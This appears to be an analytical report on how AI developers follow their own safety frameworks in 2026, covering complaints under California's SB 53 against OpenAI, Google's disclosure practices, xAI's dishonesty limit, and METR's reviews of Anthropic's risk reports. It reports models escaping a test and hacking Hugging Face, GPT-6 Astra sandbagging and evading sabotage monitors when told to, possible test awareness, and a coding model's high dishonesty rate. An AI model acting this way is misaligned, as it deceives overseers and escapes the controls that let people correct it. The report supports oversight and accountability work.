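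Google has also kept to the policy it announced in April 2025 of publishing its fuller safety report only "once per model family". In July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still listed a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro. Many entries in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card refer readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card. Mowshowitz called the 3.1 Pro card's brief summary of the severe-risk tests better than nothing but "rather unacceptable" for a leading model. The card for *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, one of Google DeepMind's smaller models, likewise refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for known limitations and acceptable uses.

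Google now releases models so often that even short delays matter. By early September 2026, it had released four Flash models in 106 days, according to *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026). At that rate, detailed results published 34 days after a model's release would come out at about the time Google released the next model.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a public list that includes Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 September), Gemini 4 Argon (13 October) and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (5 November), shows no clear sign of such a delay. But the list gives only one date for each card, which may be the date of its latest update. Google could make its record much easier to check by adding each model's release date and the date of the card's first version.

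In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial in which Singapore's AI Safety Institute and three other organisations would test a Flash Lite model on confidential questions, using a system designed to keep those questions out of future training. This should make the scores more trustworthy, but the trial covers one of Google's smaller models and does not address when Google publishes its own results.

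Google DeepMind revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. Google now defines external deployment as releasing a model to anyone outside the company, which is close to what the lawmakers had requested and would clearly cover an "experimental" release to the public. But the section on disclosure has no timetable for publishing test results.

Google also made it easier to avoid a new assessment when it updates a model. Under the 2025 version, a material increase in performance required one. Under the 2026 version, Google must also believe that the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. A more favourable commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, praises the revision for explaining more clearly when Google reassesses a model, and notes that, unlike Anthropic, Google has not written a separate, weaker document for legal compliance.

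The explanation is clearer, and it makes sense not to repeat every test after a harmless improvement. But Google uses the same two conditions to decide whether it has substantially modified a model, and a substantial modification also triggers new disclosures under SB 53. If Google released an update like Deep Think's today, it could accept that performance had risen sharply and still decide that the change required neither a full assessment nor a new public document.

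## The Midas Project's complaints that OpenAI broke California law

The Midas Project's two complaints against OpenAI in 2026 depend on the exact wording of OpenAI's safety frameworks, which California's SB 53 requires the company to follow. In February the group said OpenAI had launched its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. In September it said OpenAI had published three system cards without the risk ratings promised in a newer framework. OpenAI denies breaking the law. The frameworks' text supports most of the first complaint but only part of the second.

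### The February complaint

Readers can check each step of the complaint in documents that OpenAI published. The complaint starts from OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports three kinds of hacking test: competition puzzles, flaws in real web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI was not certain that the model met its definition of "High" cybersecurity capability, partly because the simulated networks had no active defences. But it could not rule this out, so it treated the model as High and announced that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

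OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety framework, lists those safeguards in a table. For a model with High cybersecurity capability, the table includes security controls, safeguards against misuse, and the disputed item, "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment safeguards should stop a model that deceives its developers, sabotages their research or tries to escape their control. Nobody accused OpenAI of ignoring misuse, and testers spent 3,526 hours looking for ways past one of its misuse filters.

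The disputed clause covers "large-scale" use of a model inside the company, but news coverage blurred this detail. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports the allegation that the safeguards were missing "before deployment", which most readers would take to mean the public release. A public release would not trigger the clause if OpenAI's own staff barely used the model. The framework does not define "large-scale". In the system card, however, OpenAI names GPT-5.3-Codex among the models it had deployed internally, and describes a large monitoring system for its staff's use of Codex. OpenAI did not argue in its defence that this use was too small to count.

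Finally, the Midas Project points to OpenAI's concession in the card that its asynchronous monitoring, which examined the model's work after the fact, does not prevent harm in a way "that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". In a Safeguards Report, OpenAI's staff explain why a model's safeguards are good enough, and an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the report. The Midas Project therefore argues that OpenAI deployed a High model without the safeguards it had promised, and that it broke SB 53 by breaking its own framework. OpenAI published a separate framework for legal compliance only in May, so in February the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the document that the law covered.

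### Whether the clause depends on autonomy

Before the complaint, OpenAI had addressed the issue in a note in the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that its wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that every High rating for cybersecurity requires the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only for models that also have long-range autonomy, which it defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and therefore did not require misalignment safeguards. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53 and similar laws.

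The best evidence for this reading is in the same row of the table, in the column describing the risk. OpenAI explains there that models able to bypass its monitoring could be dangerous "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". If the danger arises only when a model has both abilities, it would be reasonable to require the safeguards only then. A second table, on capabilities that OpenAI is still researching, gives this reading a little more support. The "potential response" it lists for long-range autonomy is a misalignment report for any model that also has a High rating.

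But the clause doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI limited it to large-scale internal deployment and could as easily have added a condition about autonomy. The second table doesn't supply that condition, because it covers High ratings in every category, including biology and AI self-improvement, for which the main table requires no misalignment safeguards. The two tables are consistent if a High cybersecurity rating always triggers the safeguards and long-range autonomy extends them to the other categories.

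The framework's appendix on misalignment is worse for OpenAI. It lists five claims that the company could use to show that it has met the High standard, and one may be enough. The claims are that the model cannot act autonomously, that it has good values, that it reliably follows instructions, that people and other AI systems oversee it well enough, and that its computing environment leaves it no way to do harm. OpenAI would support the first claim with tests of long-range autonomy. If the clause applied only to models with long-range autonomy, no model it covered could qualify that way, and OpenAI would have had no reason to include the claim.

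So the text better supports the critics' reading. That reading is also less drastic than it sounds, because OpenAI could still avoid building new safeguards if it showed through tests that the model lacked autonomy and put the evidence in a Safeguards Report. On OpenAI's own reading, it did not owe a report.

OpenAI's claim of ambiguity has some basis. In April 2025 an outside critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that a High cybersecurity rating "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards, and found the result of a close reading "confusing". The critic also called OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety" and had no reason to help it, so this is good evidence that the confusion existed ten months before OpenAI needed it as a defence. But the same critic thought cybersecurity was the only category that clearly triggered the safeguards. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general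 counsel, read the documents in February and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Mowshowitz and Adler reached the same conclusion.

The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This argument is hard to rebut. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and similar reasoning applies to a safety framework, though it is not a contract. OpenAI chose the words and could have changed them at any time, provided that it published the new version and its reasons. Instead, it explained its intention in the system card for the model in question and promised to amend the framework later. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the potential violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

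OpenAI could have argued more broadly that its framework contains no firm promise of safeguards for it to break. It calls the safeguards in its table "guidelines", and the framework lets the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, make every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* that the document contains no such promise. This defence might work in court, but it would be awkward for a company to make in public.

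### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy

Under either reading, OpenAI's position depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and its evidence for this was weak. OpenAI says in the system card that it has no robust tests for this ability. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

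The card itself contains evidence that supports the critics. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model before release and found that it kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks for tens of hours, and was still producing new results after processing more than 50 million tokens (small chunks of text). OpenAI also said it could not rule out that the model could automate a whole cyberattack, which is close to the company's own example of long-range autonomy.

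The two judgements do not strictly contradict each other. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy includes deceiving people where an attack calls for it, and attacking an undefended simulated network is easier than attacking a real one. But OpenAI chose caution when it was in doubt about hacking and chose to do less when it was in doubt about autonomy, and this inconsistency is the weakest part of its defence.

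OpenAI had some evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was safe to use internally. Its monitoring suggested that the model had a "low propensity for misalignment", and under the framework, a clean record in use counts as evidence that a model has good values. OpenAI might have been able to write a passable Safeguards Report on that basis, but it is much harder to argue that the company did not need to write one.

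### What followed the February complaint

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. On the day Nolan's article appeared, Fortune moved OpenAI's denial higher and changed the headline to make clear that the company disputed the allegation. The correction did not withdraw any part of the complaint, but many people read only the headline, so the change probably made the accusation look less settled to them.

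The same safeguard came up again in July, after OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. Although the incident can't settle what the clause meant in February, it made the dispute look much more important, because a monitor that checks the logs afterwards cannot stop a model from breaking out.

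By September OpenAI had tightened its internal rules. The *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, describes stricter isolation and monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning. A model must also pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. The Midas Project had found similar measures missing in February. The Hugging Face incident and Astra's greater hacking ability are more likely reasons for the changes than a small nonprofit's complaint, though the complaint had identified the weakness five months before the incident.

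The clearest official action since then is the attorney general's September subpoena of OpenAI. It concerns the Hugging Face incident, so it may never lead to a ruling on what the clause required.

### The September complaint

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports on a second complaint by the Midas Project, in which the group accuses OpenAI of at least three violations of the law. The group argues that OpenAI promised to assign each new model a tier from one to three for each of four kinds of risk, but published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

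OpenAI again said that it was "confident" in its compliance. It added that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". OpenAI did not explain in either statement why the tiers were missing, or offer to add them. The second statement is also irrelevant, because SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow the framework it designated, whichever one it considers the foundation.

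OpenAI could have answered better by quoting the document. In it, OpenAI promises to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere, but it does not promise to publish the tiers themselves. OpenAI also defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, so it had none to publish for that category. For two of the other categories, readers can largely work out the tier themselves, because OpenAI copied the definitions of Tiers 2 and 3 almost word for word from the High and Critical levels in its Preparedness Framework.

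| Category | Tiers defined | What readers can work out for GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | Three | Tier 3, since OpenAI rated the model Critical |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | The tier that matches its biological and chemical rating |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Nothing |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly exploratory | No tier, although the card reports many relevant tests |

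The complaint is strongest on loss of control, for which the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating. Fortune went too far in reporting that no section of the system cards corresponds to any of the four categories. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has long sections on alignment and on how easily people can monitor the model, including outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, but it omits OpenAI's conclusion about loss of control.

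OpenAI puts a model in Tier 2 for loss of control if it matches an expert human on complex, sustained work and can "reliably evade detection", including by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that Astra, when told to evade monitoring, could underperform on tests without being caught and could "sometimes" evade the monitors on certain sabotage tasks. Without a published tier, readers can't tell whether OpenAI thinks this falls short of "reliably".

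A missing tier does not mean that a safeguard was missing, because OpenAI's framework does not tie particular safeguards to tiers. Fortune reported that OpenAI had committed to different safeguards for each tier, but beyond a general promise not to deploy a model that is too risky, OpenAI commits only to "appropriate" measures.

The Midas Project would have had a stronger case if it had asked whether OpenAI ever assigned the tiers. OpenAI says in the framework that it reviews the tiers for every category when deciding whether to accept a model's remaining risk. If it set no loss-of-control tier for Astra, it probably skipped a step it had committed to, and if it did set one, it could have reported the tier in a sentence. Outsiders cannot find out which happened, but the attorney general could ask OpenAI.

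### Separate frameworks for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two frameworks, one describing the company's full safety policy and one written to comply with the law. Gallagher considers Anthropic's case the most important of those the Midas Project tracks, because current laws cannot address it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, suggesting that the law would make every company spell out how it handles risk, and then wrote its thinner Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it.

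OpenAI's compliance framework is thinner than its Preparedness Framework in some ways and broader in others. It covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, neither of which is a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework. It also counts smaller harms, using the law's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

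But the compliance framework contains far fewer commitments that a critic could show OpenAI had broken, and it has no equivalent of the clause at issue in February. If OpenAI released a model like GPT-5.3-Codex today under the same two documents, the Midas Project could still argue that OpenAI had broken the Preparedness Framework, but would find it much harder to argue that OpenAI had broken the law.

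A reasonable argument for keeping two documents is that companies would probably delete their more ambitious promises if every promise carried a penalty. OpenAI makes a version of this argument when it says that the Preparedness Framework is partly meant to advance the science and may go beyond legal requirements. Keeping two documents is fair if the company is clear about which promises the law covers. It becomes a problem when the company answers a complaint about the legal document by pointing to the voluntary one, as OpenAI did in September.

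The penalties give companies little reason to worry. Gallagher compares SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. Three maximum penalties would total about 0.0004% of that valuation, so bad publicity and the cost of an investigation probably matter more to OpenAI.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

Companies may not follow even a clear rule. Unlike OpenAI's clause, xAI's limit on dishonesty was numerical. xAI still released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, above the limit of 50%, on the grounds that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher classifies this case as "Ignoring the rules" and OpenAI's as "Evading the rules".

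The two defences are very similar, though. In each case the company claimed an exception that was not in the text of its rule, after a model had met the condition for stronger action. Google's first explanation of Deep Think also in effect exempted a stronger system from a rule. Any of these exceptions might make sense on its merits. A coding assistant, for instance, has fewer occasions than a chatbot to lie to people about facts. But a company that believed in an exception could have written it down before it saw the test result.

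Gallagher calls Grok 4.1 Thinking's later score of 49% an "honesty rate", but the score is under xAI's limit only if it measures how often the model lied. The mistake doesn't affect the case of Grok Code Fast 1, but a group that accuses companies of misreading their own documents needs to get such details right.

xAI could not have broken SB 53 with either the framework or the coding model in August 2025, because the law took effect the following January. If a large developer covered by the law did the same today, the attorney general would have an easier case than against OpenAI, since the number leaves so little to interpret. That gives companies a reason to avoid numbers. When the Midas Project graded sixteen companies on their Seoul promises, it found vague risk thresholds at all of them, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell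 Short*. No company got more than a B-, and six got an F.

Checking a company against its own words therefore works best on companies that make precise promises. A developer that commits to nothing specific is hard to fault this way, so the method needs to be paired with a scorecard like SaferAI's, which penalizes vague wording. The checker also has to read the whole document, since the appendix strengthened the complaint in February and the words "where appropriate and practicable" weakened it in September.

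### OpenAI's subpoenas and the group's funding

OpenAI and the Midas Project were already adversaries by 2026. In June 2025 the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, published a long investigation of OpenAI's leadership and its plan to restructure. Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) said the plan would weaken the company's legal obligations. By October OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). OpenAI issued the subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, as part of its court battle with Elon Musk, who owns its competitor xAI.

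The nonprofits called the demands far too broad and saw them as intimidation. Johnston said OpenAI wanted the Midas Project's communications with journalists and lawmakers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Calvin, whose group Encode had campaigned for SB 53, said a sheriff's deputy served him at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* quotes Calvin's account, in which he said the documents OpenAI wanted about Musk's role in founding Encode did not exist.

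Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said OpenAI was preserving evidence for the Musk case and looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He said that Encode had taken Musk's side early on and that using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only submitted comments on harmonising the law with other standards. In 2026, Constantin still described SB 53 as a law that OpenAI had opposed. Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, accused the groups of evading the question of "who is really funding them" and said their backers might own stakes in competitors worth billions of dollars, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

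OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk was funding the campaign against its restructuring, but a request about funding would have covered that. OpenAI had much less need for a watchdog's correspondence with reporters and legislators. Demanding that correspondence can do harm even if the group never hands anything over, because employees who know about a breach may stop talking to critics whose files could end up with their employer. The Midas Project is also an unlikely front for Musk, since it has criticised xAI at least as harshly as OpenAI.

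The group's known finances suggest a very small operation. On a fundraising page in late 2024, The Midas Project's founder wrote that it had run since that summer on less than $25,000 and volunteers' help, with Johnston as its only full-time employee. Most of the money came from individual donors. The largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the group had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants. These figures predate both the subpoena and the complaints about SB 53, so they don't show who funds the group now, which was O'Leary's question. The group would be more credible if it published a current list of its large donors, particularly since it demands transparency from others.

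Anyone can read OpenAI's clause and system card and decide whether the Midas Project has interpreted them correctly, so the group's funding matters less than it would if the complaints relied on anonymous sources or private data. Its backers' interests could still affect which companies it examines and how closely.

Johnston admitted in 2024 that the group did not have a strong record of getting companies to change their practices, and thought it was still too small for them to take seriously. He had also heard that some institutions found it hard to fund such adversarial work because of the legal and reputational risk, a concern that OpenAI's subpoena is unlikely to have eased.

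## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The nonprofit METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports with the company's cooperation, unlike the Midas Project, which builds its complaints from public documents. Anthropic shows METR nonpublic material and keeps some control over what METR publishes. METR published five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, and mostly agreed with Anthropic about how large the risks were. But in May 2026 it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, and in November it thought Anthropic might already have crossed a threshold that the company had publicly said it had not reached.

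| Published | What METR reviewed | What METR worked from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, plus written and spoken answers |
| 12 March 2026 | Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other materials |
| 8 May 2026 | Section on automated research in the February risk report | The report and non-public materials |
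| 20 October 2026 | Section on misalignment in the August risk report | Anthropic's internal version of the report, and nothing else |
| 5 November 2026 | Section on automated research in the August risk report | The private report, internal data and interviews |

### The two sabotage reports

In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read drafts with and without redactions, so it could judge whether the redactions were fair. It found that the reasons Anthropic gave in public justified them on balance, and that the published version marked them accurately. METR also asked for more evidence, which led to several revisions of both Anthropic's report and METR's review. According to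 Anthropic, METR and an internal team that wrote a separate review both endorsed its estimate of the risk but doubted parts of the argument and evidence.

Readers of the final report benefited from those revisions, but they could not easily tell how good Anthropic's argument had been before METR saw it. METR also acknowledged that its methods at the time would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

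For the next sabotage report, METR dealt with this problem by reviewing two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026, and explaining how its reviews of them differed. METR (2026) thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. According to an automated summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR judged the risk to be low and called for deeper analysis. METR was concerned, among other things, that some misbehaviour might have gone undetected and that Opus 4.6 might have known when it was being tested, which would make its good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

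### May 2026: the right conclusion, poorly supported

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. More than two months later, METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

Much of the criticism was about Anthropic's survey of its own staff about their use of the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". This small error favoured Anthropic's conclusion, and a single answer can noticeably change the results of a small survey.

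METR's own research on programmers gave it a further reason to distrust this kind of evidence. In its early 2025 experiment, experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although they believed it had made them faster. A year later, METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than before, but it could not determine by how much from its new experiment. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. A staff survey is unlikely to settle the question if the effect is this hard to measure in a controlled experiment.

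Anthropic's reasoning also had a gap. The company had focused on whether a model could fully automate research, but a model that only makes human researchers much faster could also add to the danger. This gap became the main issue in November.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. But by May, METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any important field. The lack of such reports is reasonable evidence for a model that had been on sale for months, but it would be much weaker evidence for a model that only Anthropic's staff could use.

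METR then wrote an updated review, covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. It promised a further review if Anthropic's final wording affected its opinions, and it referred readers to the original review, which assessed the report as METR first received it. This was a good arrangement because it let Anthropic correct its report without erasing the record of its errors.

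Anthropic's argument relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including its internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. Even in its updated review, METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold that evidence.

### October 2026: a veto that Anthropic did not use

METR next reviewed the section of the August report in which Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their assessment as "relatively lightweight". They had the internal version of the report but no other evidence.

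Anthropic had the right to block this review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to the company's comments and say that none of their conclusions changed. Anthropic had recruited them before it announced better access for independent evaluators, and they expect future reviews to have different terms.

An unused veto can still affect a review, because a reviewer who knows about it may soften a finding in advance. The reviewers' statement that they changed no conclusions during publication rules out direct interference at that stage, but not earlier softening.

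Anthropic had also asked its own model, Claude, to review the section, and published the result. According to The Next Web, Claude's review criticised Anthropic for redacting all details of an incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment. It argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract description, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". METR's reviewers had the advantage of reading the internal version, where they presumably saw the redacted details.

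METR also assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, under terms that let Anthropic edit the summary METR drafted for the system card. METR approved the final text and took no payment (METR, 2026). Edits are harder for readers to allow for than redactions, which can be marked, because edits usually leave no trace.

### Eleven weeks of access

By spring 2026, outside researchers wanted better evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called the existing evidence "extremely limited" and proposed that the company either publish its modelling or let third parties review it privately.

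For a more ambitious review, Anthropic gave METR internal data and arranged about 15 interviews with staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, together with a shorter review of the August risk report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, which over 11 weeks is roughly half a year of one person's time.

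METR saw benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, figures on the computing power used to train models, staff numbers, and forecasts for a future model. It also learned when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's employees. These dates are useful because an unreleased model can help build its successor long before outsiders know the model exists.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter.

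METR took no payment for the assessment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict checked their work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed all of this.

### How the capability index works

METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index to combine many benchmarks into one score, so that analysts can compare models that took different tests. In simplified form, the method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

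score = σ(a × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Analysts estimate C, D and a together from a table of scores. The units are arbitrary, so a rise of ten points means little by itself. The relevant comparison is between how fast the line rises before and after October 2025.

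According to METR, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

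The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second range is wider mainly because analysts have to assume how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and that assumption matters most when models score close to 100%. On the curve above, going from 98% to 99% takes a larger increase in capability than going from 50% to 60%. With a slightly different curve, the same high scores could imply much faster or slower progress. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so more of its results fall in this range. According to Brinsa, METR thought that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, which is a reason not to dismiss 1.1 or 2.9 as outliers.

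The choice of tests can also change the scores. Anthropic calculated the index for Claude Opus 4.8 from 11 evaluations instead of the previous 25, and the scores of earlier models shifted slightly, according to *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*.

The acceleration figure also depends on Anthropic's pace before October 2025. Anthropic may have had a slow period then, or its older scores may understate what its models could do. If its real pace in those months was a quarter faster than the index indicates, the acceleration falls from 1.9 times to about 1.5. METR gets a lower figure, 1.4, when it includes every developer's models. It suggests this could be because Anthropic's early scores are understated or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

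Patterns other than a steady acceleration also fit METR's data. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways. One version has a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace. dprkay accepts that METR's data rule out a jump with no acceleration afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue for one step up and no lasting change, but that the unreleased internal models make this untenable.

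METR based its judgement on more than the index, and its team was not unanimous. Most members thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that can be graded. AP (2026) began its story without this qualification, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". It remains unclear whether models are improving that fast at open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

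### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

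Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers would have to be. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Progress in capabilities comes from growth in training compute and from better algorithms. Suppose these used to contribute c and s to the yearly rate of progress. If the total doubles while compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve x times as fast:

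c + x × s = 2 × (c + s), so x = 2 + c/s

If compute used to contribute half as much as algorithms, x is 2.5, and if they contributed equally, x is 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

Better algorithms require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute grows no faster than before, researchers' output has to rise by a factor of x squared, or 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10 because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster.

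In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the calculated figure. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and in May it had criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey that was better than these polls. Two uncertain numbers can easily agree by chance. The calculation is more useful as a reminder that doubling a company's progress takes far more than doubling its researchers' speed.

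Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. If AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, because otherwise their extra ideas would wait in a queue. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

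This doesn't contradict METR's finding on training compute, because experiments use a separate part of the budget. But the argument depends on Anthropic having expanded that part in line with AI's contribution, and having an incentive to do so doesn't prove that it did. The two estimates also differ partly because they measure different things. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, one could reasonably credit AI with some of what the compute achieved. The distinction still matters for policy, since a large role for experiment compute would, Tadepalli argues, strengthen the case for rules that restrict it.

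### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 has two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect its progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to its research, and automation by AI, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, must be a plausible cause. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes to the policy.

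In the public version of that report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

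METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because a gap of 0.03 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any estimate of this kind. The public wording did match Anthropic's best guess, and nothing in the private text suggests that the company believed it had passed the threshold. But by leaving out its doubts, Anthropic made a close call look settled on the one number that determined whether its own rule applied.

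METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but adds that these models may plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Both can be true because the threshold is an early warning. A company can reach it while its models still can't do the most important research by themselves, and METR found that this was the case in October. Staff did describe "signs of life", early hints that such work might be possible soon.

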